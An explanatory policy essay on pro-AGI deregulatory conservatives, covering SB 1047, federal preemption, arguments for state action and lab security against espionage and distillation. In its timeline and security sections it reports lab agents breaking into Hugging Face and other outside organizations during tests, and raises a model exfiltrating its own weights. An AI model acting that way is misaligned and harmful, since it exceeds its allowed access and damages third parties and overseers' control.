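# Why deregulatory conservatives who expect AGI endorse state intervention

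## Who these conservatives are and which rules they oppose

Some American conservatives oppose most proposed safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years or a couple of decades. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Because they expect AGI, they want the federal government to protect the companies building it from spies, restrict exports of AI chips, speed up construction of power plants and data centers, and test the most capable models.

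A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Most of that money goes into training, an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for others to download and modify, which is loosely called "open source". A precautionary rule restricts a technology, or requires permission for it, before anyone has shown harm, such as the requirement to prove a drug safe before selling it.

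### Hammond, Ball and their forecasts

These conservatives' main institution is the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington. FAI started an AI policy program in April 2023 and renamed it Super Intelligence Policy on November 2, 2026. The program's director, Samuel Hammond, is a Canadian-born economist who worked for the Canadian government and ran social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, according to FAI's *Samuel Hammond* (2026). In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *The Narrow Path*, he said he had been a "hardcore libertarian" until he read more history and concluded that property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom arose in part because states grew stronger.

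Dean Ball is the other recurring figure in the debate. He worked at the Hoover Institution from 2022 to 2024, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and he writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. In 2025 he spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI strategy, and then joined FAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) first reported that he would lead a team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) announced that he would start on July 6, 2026 and remain a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. Ball wrote his case against California's safety bill before he worked at the White House, FAI or OpenAI. Since July he has been writing while employed by a company that frontier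 rules would bind, although OpenAI publishes his posts as personal views.

Both men have said when they expect AGI. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (2023), Hammond called systems that can emulate humans on most tasks "plausible this decade and probable within 15 years". He relied on a forecasting model from the research group Epoch, which estimates how much computation an AI model would need before a reader could no longer tell its output from an expert's. For an original scientific manuscript, the estimate was about 10^32 arithmetic operations. Based on projections of hardware, spending and algorithms, Epoch's model gave 2036 as the median date for AI that transforms the economy and 2029 as the most likely year. Hammond thought this forecast was cautious, since growing knowledge of the human brain and of the inner workings of neural networks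 should let developers do better than brute-force imitation.

By November 2026 Hammond was making a stronger claim, writing in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that frontier models are "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition". He now applies the term to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions" and may soon do so in every domain. That is a lower standard than the one he gave Congress in 2023, when he defined AGI as human-level performance or better at any task. His announcement does not establish that AI meets the earlier standard.

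Ball told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%", and that a general form of it would arrive in perhaps five to ten years. He meant a system robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains. He doubts that such a system could quickly remake the physical world, because factories, weapons and equipment take years to replace. He rates the odds of a model turning on humanity as low but not zero. He worries more that AI could raise output while most people lose economic standing.

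### SB 1047

The rule that did most to define the group's opposition was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Its purpose, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, was to set guardrails for the most powerful models and so avoid the catastrophic possibilities that experts had raised. The first version covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a millionth of the figure in Hammond's forecast, and any model of similar performance. Before training began, the developer had to choose between two routes:

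- It could make a "positive safety determination", certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. That meant, among other things, the capability to make it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Failing that, it had to secure the weights, build in a means of full shutdown, follow outside safety standards and refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

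Ball attacked the bill within days in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. His main objection was that nobody can make the required determination honestly, because models acquire abilities during training that their developers did not forecast, and whether a model can help attack a water plant depends on the plant's defenses. For example, he had GPT-4 draft a message asking a wastewater plant's employees to reset their passwords, which a hacker could use for phishing and an IT director could send in good faith. He added that Apple could not guarantee that criminals would never use a MacBook it had yet to build. He argued that open models would fare worst, because a developer would have to answer for whatever strangers later did to the weights. The bill would also catch startups that found cheaper ways to build models, since it covered models based on their performance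 as well as computation.

Much of this criticism of the first draft was sound, but some of it went too far. Ball wrote that a developer who turned out to be wrong would be guilty of a felony, but perjury requires the signer to know the statement is false. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), a note on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, he dismissed the bill's references to models that break the law on their own as "the stuff of science fiction". In July 2026, however, a lab's agents broke into an outside company during a test.

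Other conservatives also opposed SB 1047. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* objected to its "impossibly high pre-deployment standards" and loose definitions. The legislature passed the bill after amendments, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Kevin Frazier said on the Lawfare podcast that the bill had by then become a "litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community.

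Ball told 80,000 Hours that the late amendments to SB 1047 had left him only moderately opposed, mainly over liability and the use of training computation as a threshold. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and he concluded that dangerous capabilities were closer than he had thought. In 2025 he supported SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor bill.

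His case against early rules is therefore mostly about timing. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he argued for waiting until someone had demonstrated catastrophic risk more clearly, and for leaving frontier rules to Washington. He told 80,000 Hours that laws are hard to undo and that the right law depends on technical facts nobody yet knows. For example, AI systems might come to learn on the job by holding more text in working memory, which would change little about how to govern them. If they learned by rewriting their own weights instead, the risks would be different, and a law written for the wrong case would work badly. He also expects AGI to change government itself, which makes him reluctant to extend the authority of old agencies to cover it.

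Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that a legislature that waits for clarity may act too late, whereas rules adopted early leave time to find out what works. Ball's own history lends this some support, because in roughly a month he went from thinking a frontier bill was premature to thinking the danger was near, and no legislature moves that fast. But SB 53 passed a year later, and as Ball points out, no catastrophe occurred in between that SB 1047 would have prevented.

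### Biden's order and the state bills

Hammond, one of these conservatives, praised the central safety provision of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The provision used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to require testing and disclosure from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), given to a House subcommittee that December, he called this step possibly controversial but warranted, since it singled out the few companies trying to build AGI and left the rest of AI research alone. He asked Congress to guard against "mission creep" in the reporting duties. He was more worried that the order's new boards and officers inside federal agencies might spend their time policing ordinary software and slow the government's own use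 of AI.

He generalized the point a few months later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety Five Theses on AI* (2024), calling oversight of AGI labs "prudent" and most proposed AI regulations "ill-conceived or premature". He favored targeted regulation of the labs and broad deregulation of most other sectors, because he thought old laws in fields such as medicine and finance would obstruct AI more than new AI laws would. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, including the part Hammond had welcomed.

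State legislatures were taking up hundreds of AI bills. In the same theses, Hammond urged states to modernize their agencies and to avoid "an incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations". To prevent such a patchwork, the Trump administration favors preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress can write a federal standard as a ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, or as a floor, which allows them to.

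A president cannot strike down state laws by executive order, so Trump's order of December 2025 worked indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to look for federal money they could withhold from states with burdensome ones. In March 2026, according to a Hoover Institution paper, the White House released a legislative framework urging Congress to set a uniform national standard. Congress had not passed one by June. After the November elections, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a bipartisan frontier AI bill to preempt only the less stringent state laws. The bill would then set a minimum standard that states could exceed, which is nearly the opposite of what the administration had asked for.

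Ball is now more comfortable with state AI laws than the administration is. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he spoke well of the converging disclosure requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He thinks the patchwork problem lies in messier statutes, such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services.

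### Neighbors on the right, and allies outside it

Libertarians share these conservatives' dislike of precautionary rules but doubt the case for state action. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) treats regulation that slows AI and government control of AI as equally dangerous, and proposes training the models themselves to respect liberty. Hammond, by contrast, told a conservative audience in The Blaze's *The third way* (2026) that "we need a strong state to enforce property and contract and our rights", provided that law binds the state. Populists want to restrain the companies. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis among the skeptics who fear for jobs, children and local communities and favor measures such as limits on data centers. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the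 Machines?* reported that the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders in September 2026.

The people between these positions form a loose group with no party, platform or membership. The American Conservative places Ball with Silicon Valley's techno-optimists and credits FAI with being able to speak to every camp, but warns that the camps are "broad tendencies rather than rigid sects". Ball and Hammond disagree on substance. Hammond has called computation thresholds about as light-touch and well-targeted as regulation gets, at least as a stopgap, while Ball expects them to age badly. Ball entered the field to defend open source, which Hammond considers mostly a red herring. Ball also does not reliably support the administration he served. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he described drawing "a firm line in the sand" against some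 of its actions toward AI companies.

Some allies in the argument do not call themselves conservatives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for deep government involvement in AGI in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution interview, an oblique line in the Action Plan about combining the nation's data centers in a crisis resembles his ideas.

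The political setting shifted several times while these arguments were under way:

- **January 2025:** Trump returned to office, and people with this outlook gained posts and influence in the White House.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found in an August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.
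- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by the count of Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll that Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

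## The argument from AGI to state action

Much of the argument for state action comes from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Hammond and Ball accept parts of it and doubt others. Taken together, their writing yields this argument:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. It would give whoever has it great military and economic power.
3. A rival state, China, is competing for it or soon will be.
4. Private firms cannot supply everything the country would then need. They cannot match a foreign intelligence service, police a border, issue their own building permits or read secret reports about threats.
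5. The state should therefore supply what firms cannot.

All three men hold the first premise. The second and third are mainly Aschenbrenner's. He and Hammond argue for the fourth, and Ball accepts it for some catastrophic risks.

### How soon, and how much power

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "before the decade is out, we will have built superintelligence". He considered AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The New Atlantis quoted that phrase in its review, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, and added that he could easily be wrong. Aschenbrenner acknowledged very large error bars. He also had a financial stake in the forecast, since he was raising an investment fund on the same thesis, as Lawfare noted. Hammond relied on other people's forecasts in *White House Policy on AI* (2023),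 his testimony to the House. Median estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus then ranged from 2026 to 2031, depending on the definition of AGI.

In *Where I Stand on the Biggest AI Issues*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024, Ball expected AI to automate most of the productive work people do on computers within a decade or so, provided that chips kept improving, investment held up, the power supply grew and no war broke out over Taiwan. He called each of these conditions "a highly combustible assumption". Governments have a good deal of influence over the last two, so the timing depends partly on the policies that the forecast is supposed to justify.

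In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. This gives the first premise some support, but computing and energy are only inputs to AGI. If AGI is decades away, emergency measures such as a crash government program lose their justification. Protecting labs from ordinary theft and testing today's models for hacking skills would still make sense.

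Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the second premise is the 1991 Gulf War. *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, describes how an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the coalition's lead in 1991. He thought such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them. He also expected robot factories to let the leading country's economy grow by tens of percent a year.

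The analogy is incomplete because the coalition won with guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better tank sights that it had already built and issued to trained soldiers, whereas a lead in AI is at first only a lead in research. Ball told 80,000 Hours that some American nuclear submarines will stay in service into the 2050s, and that connecting the military's equipment through common software could take 15 or 20 years or more. When he worked in government, the problem was getting the armed forces to use AI at all. Aschenbrenner acknowledged such obstacles but thought that superhuman hacking might disable an older military before anyone built new weapons. Ball's objection is weakest against this scenario, because a software attack does not require new submarines. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that AI agents can attack this way, although a company's servers are a much easier target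 than an army's.

If AGI brings power only slowly, there is little reason to race for a decisive lead. Defending against misuse would still matter, because a terrorist with an engineered virus can do enormous harm without any lead over the United States.

### China and the value of a lead

In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked Chinese models with those of the second tier of American labs, but he thought China could catch up if it managed to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. Over ten years China had also added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. This evidence concerns what China could do rather than what its leaders intended, and he wrote only of "if and when" they wake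 up to AGI. He conceded that they might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he thought it unwise to count on either.

He considered a treaty unrealistic, reasoning from nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a cheat who secretly built a few more gained little. If countries had almost no warheads, the same cheat could dominate the others. An AI treaty resembles this second case if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, because each side then has a strong reason to break out first. If such a lead does not decide much, cheating gains less and a treaty becomes easier to keep.

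Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, which a country only two months ahead would not dare to do. Once the American lead was secure, he would have the United States offer China the benefits of the technology and a promise of noninterference in return for limits on the technology's spread. But China can reason in the same way, and if both governments speed up to gain time for caution, neither may end up with any.

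Some skeptics reject the idea of a race entirely. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls "AI 2027", a well-known scenario of American and Chinese rivalry over superintelligence, "speculative science fiction". The description is fair, but governments also plan for hypothetical wars. Washington's conduct is better evidence of doubt. Dubach points out that its commercial deals and looser export controls are not what Aschenbrenner expected from a government that believed him.

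Without a serious Chinese effort to build AGI, restrictions on chip sales to China would lose their main purpose, and there would be much less reason to rush the construction of power plants. Labs would still have to protect their model weights from North Korea, Iran and criminals. Testing whether models can help make biological weapons would matter just as much.

### What only a state can do

By law, only the state can arrest a spy, search cargo at a border or approve a transmission line. Permitting differs from the other two powers because the state created the obstacle itself. Aschenbrenner complained that American construction gets stuck in environmental review, permitting and regulation for a decade, and a libertarian could want to fix that without believing anything about AGI.

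In other cases, firms could act but have too little incentive. Aschenbrenner's example, in *Lock Down the Labs*, also from *Situational Awareness*, is a security measure that slows research by 10 percent. A lab that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, though the country would benefit if every lab adopted it. Requiring every lab to do so would solve the problem, but it would also be a form of regulation. He conceded that companies could probably defend against ordinary industrial espionage on their own, and said that government was indispensable only against an all-out effort by a foreign state.

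Ball makes a related point about lawsuits, which normally give companies a reason to be careful. He mocked the idea that victims of an engineered pandemic could take comfort in being able to "sue Al-Qaeda". In highlights Wiblin published from their interview, Ball argued that government is best placed to deal with catastrophic risks because insurance and liability may not handle very unlikely disasters efficiently. This argument does not support the state taking over jobs that firms and insurers can do adequately.

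Even where only the state can act, it might act badly or keep its new powers after the danger has passed. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the "narrow corridor" of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that freedom depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, producing a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy to private actors equipped with AGI. Aschenbrenner described the despotic outcome in more detail, arguing that a ruler whose police and soldiers were obedient machines would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. He was thinking of China, but he wrote that anyone would find such power hard to resist, and he could only hope that the American constitutional tradition would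 hold. The argument for state action therefore supports narrow powers under outside supervision much better than broad ones.

Hammond has a separate argument for a stronger state that does not depend on China or new weapons. He told the House that lawful uses of AI could overwhelm the government. Software agents could file and appeal requests for public records faster than any agency could answer them. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves about 50 new drug molecules in a typical year, could not cope with 5,000. In his 2023 series *AI and Leviathan*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he called for faster work on defensive uses of AI rather than a pause. The third part compares the spread of powerful AI to that of the printing press, which in his account led to civil wars and eventually to the modern nation-state. If he is right, agencies need rebuilding regardless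 of how any AI race turns out.

### The case against precautionary rules

Ball argues for waiting because he doubts that officials know enough to write good rules for AI. Researchers turned to neural networks because nobody could write down rules for folding a protein or recognizing a face, and he expects legislators to have the same difficulty with a technology that has so many uses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where We Are Headed* (2025) makes the same point: "we don't know what we are attempting to govern".

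He kept to this view even as his forecasts became more dramatic. In February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he wrote that AI systems were already doing some of the work of building their successors. He expected this to bring noticeably better models every month or two at a minimum, and thought it could lead to superintelligence within a few months to two years after automated research began in earnest. He noted that the country had no security standards for frontier models and no cybersecurity rules for the labs, but he still opposed adopting any "at this time" because he thought officials would probably make matters worse. That prediction is the least supported step in his argument. The essay gives no example of a security standard that backfired, and its own model of success, corporate auditing, relies on standards that a federal regulator oversees.

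His example of a hard-to-undo mistake is a rule that harms open models. He told 80,000 Hours that if one AI company came to be worth $50 trillion, that would be "a really big problem for us", and freely available models might keep it in check. Rules that made open models too risky to publish could therefore bring about the concentration of power that people fear. He admitted that open models might turn out to be terrible, which he saw as another reason to take only small steps for now.

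Regulators also tend to serve the industries around them. Ball expects such capture by AI companies, which could use rules to keep out new competitors, and by professions that want protection from AI. Wiblin's summary of the interview gives laws against AI mental-health services as an example. But every alternative is open to capture too. Ball warns that private bodies checking the labs could become too lenient or lobby alongside them. Federal help for an industry is at least as vulnerable, since the companies that receive it have an incentive to ask for more.

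The remaining drawback of regulation is delay. Ball predicted that regulating biological AI models would stop academic research that uses them, and he proposed regulating DNA synthesis machines instead, because a physical machine is much easier to control than a file. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark debated Ball and defended the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility will accept a long delay, since people can recover from a late invention but not from extinction. Ball can accept that reasoning and still reject the ban, because he thinks a model is very unlikely to turn on humanity.

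### How sure a policymaker should be

Ball told 80,000 Hours that he will bet his own money on his picture of the future, but that laws affecting many people need considerably more confidence. He said that being 60 or 70 percent sure leaves him worried about the results. Wiblin compared this to a doctor who recommends one treatment to a patient but would choose another for himself. Ball replied that he distrusts his intuitions enough to think that acting on them would do worse on average, and that he also dislikes imposing them on others.

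Suppose a rule does good B if the forecast behind it is right and harm H if the forecast is wrong. If the forecast has probability p of being right, the rule is worth adopting when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. At 60 percent, rejecting the rule makes sense only if H is more than one and a half times B. At 70 percent, H has to be more than two and a third times B. A licensing system that permanently entrenched two or three companies might do that much harm, but it is hard to believe that a rule that would prevent a pandemic could. In that case, Ball's position depends on his doubt that the rule would work even if the forecast came true, and on his suspicion that a forecast that feels 70 percent likely is actually less likely than that.

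The calculation applies equally to chip controls and power plants, to the extent that they depend on the same forecast. Both are easiest to justify where they would be useful even without AGI, or where the government could reverse them with little loss.

Ball's exceptions mostly fit this pattern. His clearest example is quantum computing. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that a large quantum computer would break today's encryption, and they know how to build encryption that should resist it. The government was therefore right to set standards before such a computer existed. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class, though their threats are less sharply defined. Wiblin's summary adds disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections, which would help in almost any future.

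These measures do not have to close every loophole. While in government, Ball worked on rules requiring companies that synthesize DNA to check their customers and screen the sequences they order. If screening starts at 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), a determined buyer can order pieces of 49 from several suppliers and join them. Ball accepts this gap because other defenses, such as disease surveillance, stand behind the screening. The same reasoning would support some imperfect early rules for AI models, provided they were cheap.

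### Three grounds for intervention

Officials and advocates often defend AI policies in the name of "national security" or "American leadership" without saying which of several justifications they mean. Mark Beall called for "complete mobilization" in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* and sorted the work under "protect, promote, and prepare". Those headings describe what a policy does. The reasons for having it fall under three others:

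- **National defense:** the measure stops a hostile state or group from harming the country or from gaining the means to do so.
- **Public goods:** the measure provides something that also benefits people who do not pay for it, so that markets provide too little. Economists count defense itself as a public good, but the term here covers things that would be valuable even without an enemy, such as disease surveillance or reliable methods for testing AI.
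- **Promotion of an industry:** the measure makes American companies larger, richer or quicker to build.

The case for a ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China depends on whether the goal is national defense or promoting an industry. The ban helps national defense if it leaves Chinese labs and the Chinese military with less computing power than they would otherwise have. But it hurts the American chip industry, at least in the short run, because chip makers lose customers and the money that would have paid for research. Someone who argues only from "American leadership" could therefore defend the ban or demand its repeal.

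Each ground also requires different evidence. Supporters of a defense measure have to show that it would weaken or deter an adversary, and supporters of a public good have to show that the market is not already providing enough of it. Promotion needs the most justification, because higher profits for data-center owners do not in themselves benefit anyone else.

### Five questions for comparing measures

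The label on a measure reveals little about how much it restricts people. These questions do better:

1. **Whom does it target?** Biden's 2023 order reached only a few companies, whereas Hammond thought the European Union's AI Act imposed blanket rules on a whole sector. Ball would rather identify companies by their research spending, which they already track for tax purposes.
2. **Does a developer need permission before releasing a model?** Biden's order required reports and test results but not approval. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, warns that security hawks will want more once the danger is visible: "They want to be asked for permission rather than forgiveness."
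3. **Who has to prove what?** The first draft of SB 1047 put the burden on the developer. In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person has to prove the harm.
4. **How much discretion do officials have?** Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce revise the technical conditions that triggered reporting. That allows a rule to keep up with the technology, but it also lets officials extend the rule to more companies without a vote in Congress.
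5. **Can a court review it?** A company can challenge an official's decision only if it has a legal right to do so and can learn the reasons. National security weakens both protections, because judges tend to defer to the executive and the evidence may be secret.

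## Protecting frontier labs from Chinese espionage

A spy can steal a frontier lab's model weights or training methods. A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Labs need different defenses against theft and copying, so a federal program that keeps weights safe may do nothing to stop the copying.

### What a thief can take

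Stealing a model's weights gives a spy the most complete copy of a lab's work. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who runs a stolen model escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. But frontier weights fill terabytes, so a lab can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. If a model takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and the only cable out carries at most a million bits a second, copying the model would take 16 million seconds. That is about six months, which gives the lab a good chance of noticing. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail and to obstruct legitimate work.

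The same cable would carry a 6,000-character memo in a twentieth of a second, and a memo may be enough to reveal a training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's work to these methods, which are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's improvements could match a model with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need, which would undo part of the effect of chip export controls. The main defense is to give each employee only the information their job requires.

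Distillation is a standard technique in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. It produces an imitation rather than the original weights. Labs cannot keep the outputs secret because they sell them. In September 2026 three federal agencies advised labs to verify customers' identities and watch for accounts that run around the clock or split a workload with other accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also suggested varying the answers that suspected copiers receive, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. Honest customers who looked suspicious would then get worse service without knowing the reason.

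### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) describes the protection a lab would need against one class:

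- **SL1** stops amateurs. The lab uses ordinary commercial security products and multifactor login.
- **SL2** stops most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. Weights stay on servers and never on laptops.
- **SL3** stops crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Few people may use the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult.
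- **SL4** stops most routine operations by leading state hacking groups. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the lab vets its investors.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Outside of commercial use, weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of protection.

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Intelligence services keep stocks of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and they can recruit employees or tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND identified eight methods of attack that states can use but criminals probably cannot, and warned that many companies may not have thought about them.

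The scores behind the levels are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's list of breached organizations includes several American intelligence agencies. The study is therefore good evidence that a lab on its own cannot keep out China's best hackers, but much weaker evidence that it could with federal help.

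### Where the labs stand in 2026

Labs do not publish their RAND security levels (SLs). In *Security*, an undated talk that the research organization FAR.AI hosts, the speaker could only give a personal estimate, and said that model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A lab that allowed this would not meet RAND's standard for SL2. The speaker did not name any company and expected the practice to become less common.

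Better evidence comes from people trying to reach the top security level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), published as a first draft in March, describes what SL5 would require. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that consulted security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They aim to make SL5 available to labs by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could implement it within six months of deciding to.

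The draft also describes gaps in current defenses. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor to protect their memory, and commercial chip makers do not plan for an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. Chip designers need years to change this. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an adversary has poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against a foreign intelligence service.

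They recognize that a model might act as an insider and copy its own weights out of the lab, but they leave specific defenses against this to a later version. That looks like a serious omission after the Hugging Face break-in, in which the attackers were a lab's own agents.

### The evidence of theft

The public evidence is strongest for distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" copying in an April 2026 memo quoted in TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*. The September advisory from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since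 late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used gray-market middlemen known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from.

Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China's embassy in Washington rejected the US government's accusations as an attack on China's AI industry.

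Labs can see the requests in their own records, so they have fairly good evidence that copying took place, even though they have a commercial interest in the accusation. It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models, but the number of requests does not show how good the Chinese models would have been without them. It is also unclear how much of the copying is illegal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation is not theft.

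Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two companies in China. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, the files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into supercomputers. A colleague scanned Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work during long trips to China, and Google detected unauthorized uploads only in December 2023. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. The case shows that one employee could defeat Google's internal controls, although he took designs and software rather than model weights.

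No comparable evidence exists for weights. RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, neither of which concerned Chinese spies. After the November elections, Wiblin said it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government "can and is stealing model weights" from American companies. He offered no evidence. RAND's findings support the idea that China can steal weights, but whether it is doing so remains unconfirmed. The September advisory was about distillation. Google's threat researchers reported that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and weights, but this does not show that any theft succeeded.

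The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against the claim, because a company that had Claude's weights would hardly need thousands of fake accounts to query it. But a Chinese intelligence service could have the weights without sharing them with Chinese companies. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Policymakers should treat the theft of weights as a serious possibility, but should not vote for a law on the assumption that it has already happened.

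### What people on the right want

Aschenbrenner made the most demanding proposal, in *Situational Awareness*. He predicted in June 2024 that, without much better security, labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without public proof of such a leak. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built for handling classified material. More than one person would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep trying to break in to find weaknesses.

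Some of these measures offer labs help they can refuse. Others would force them to change.

| Measure | What the government would do | Help or mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Give labs classified warnings about attackers | Help |
| Vetting and clearances | Investigate staff who handle weights or secret methods | Help if the lab asks for it; a mandate if the law bars staff without clearances |
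| Counterintelligence support | Investigate suspected spies and brief employees | Help |
| Government red teams | Attack a lab's systems to find weaknesses | Help by invitation; otherwise a mandate |
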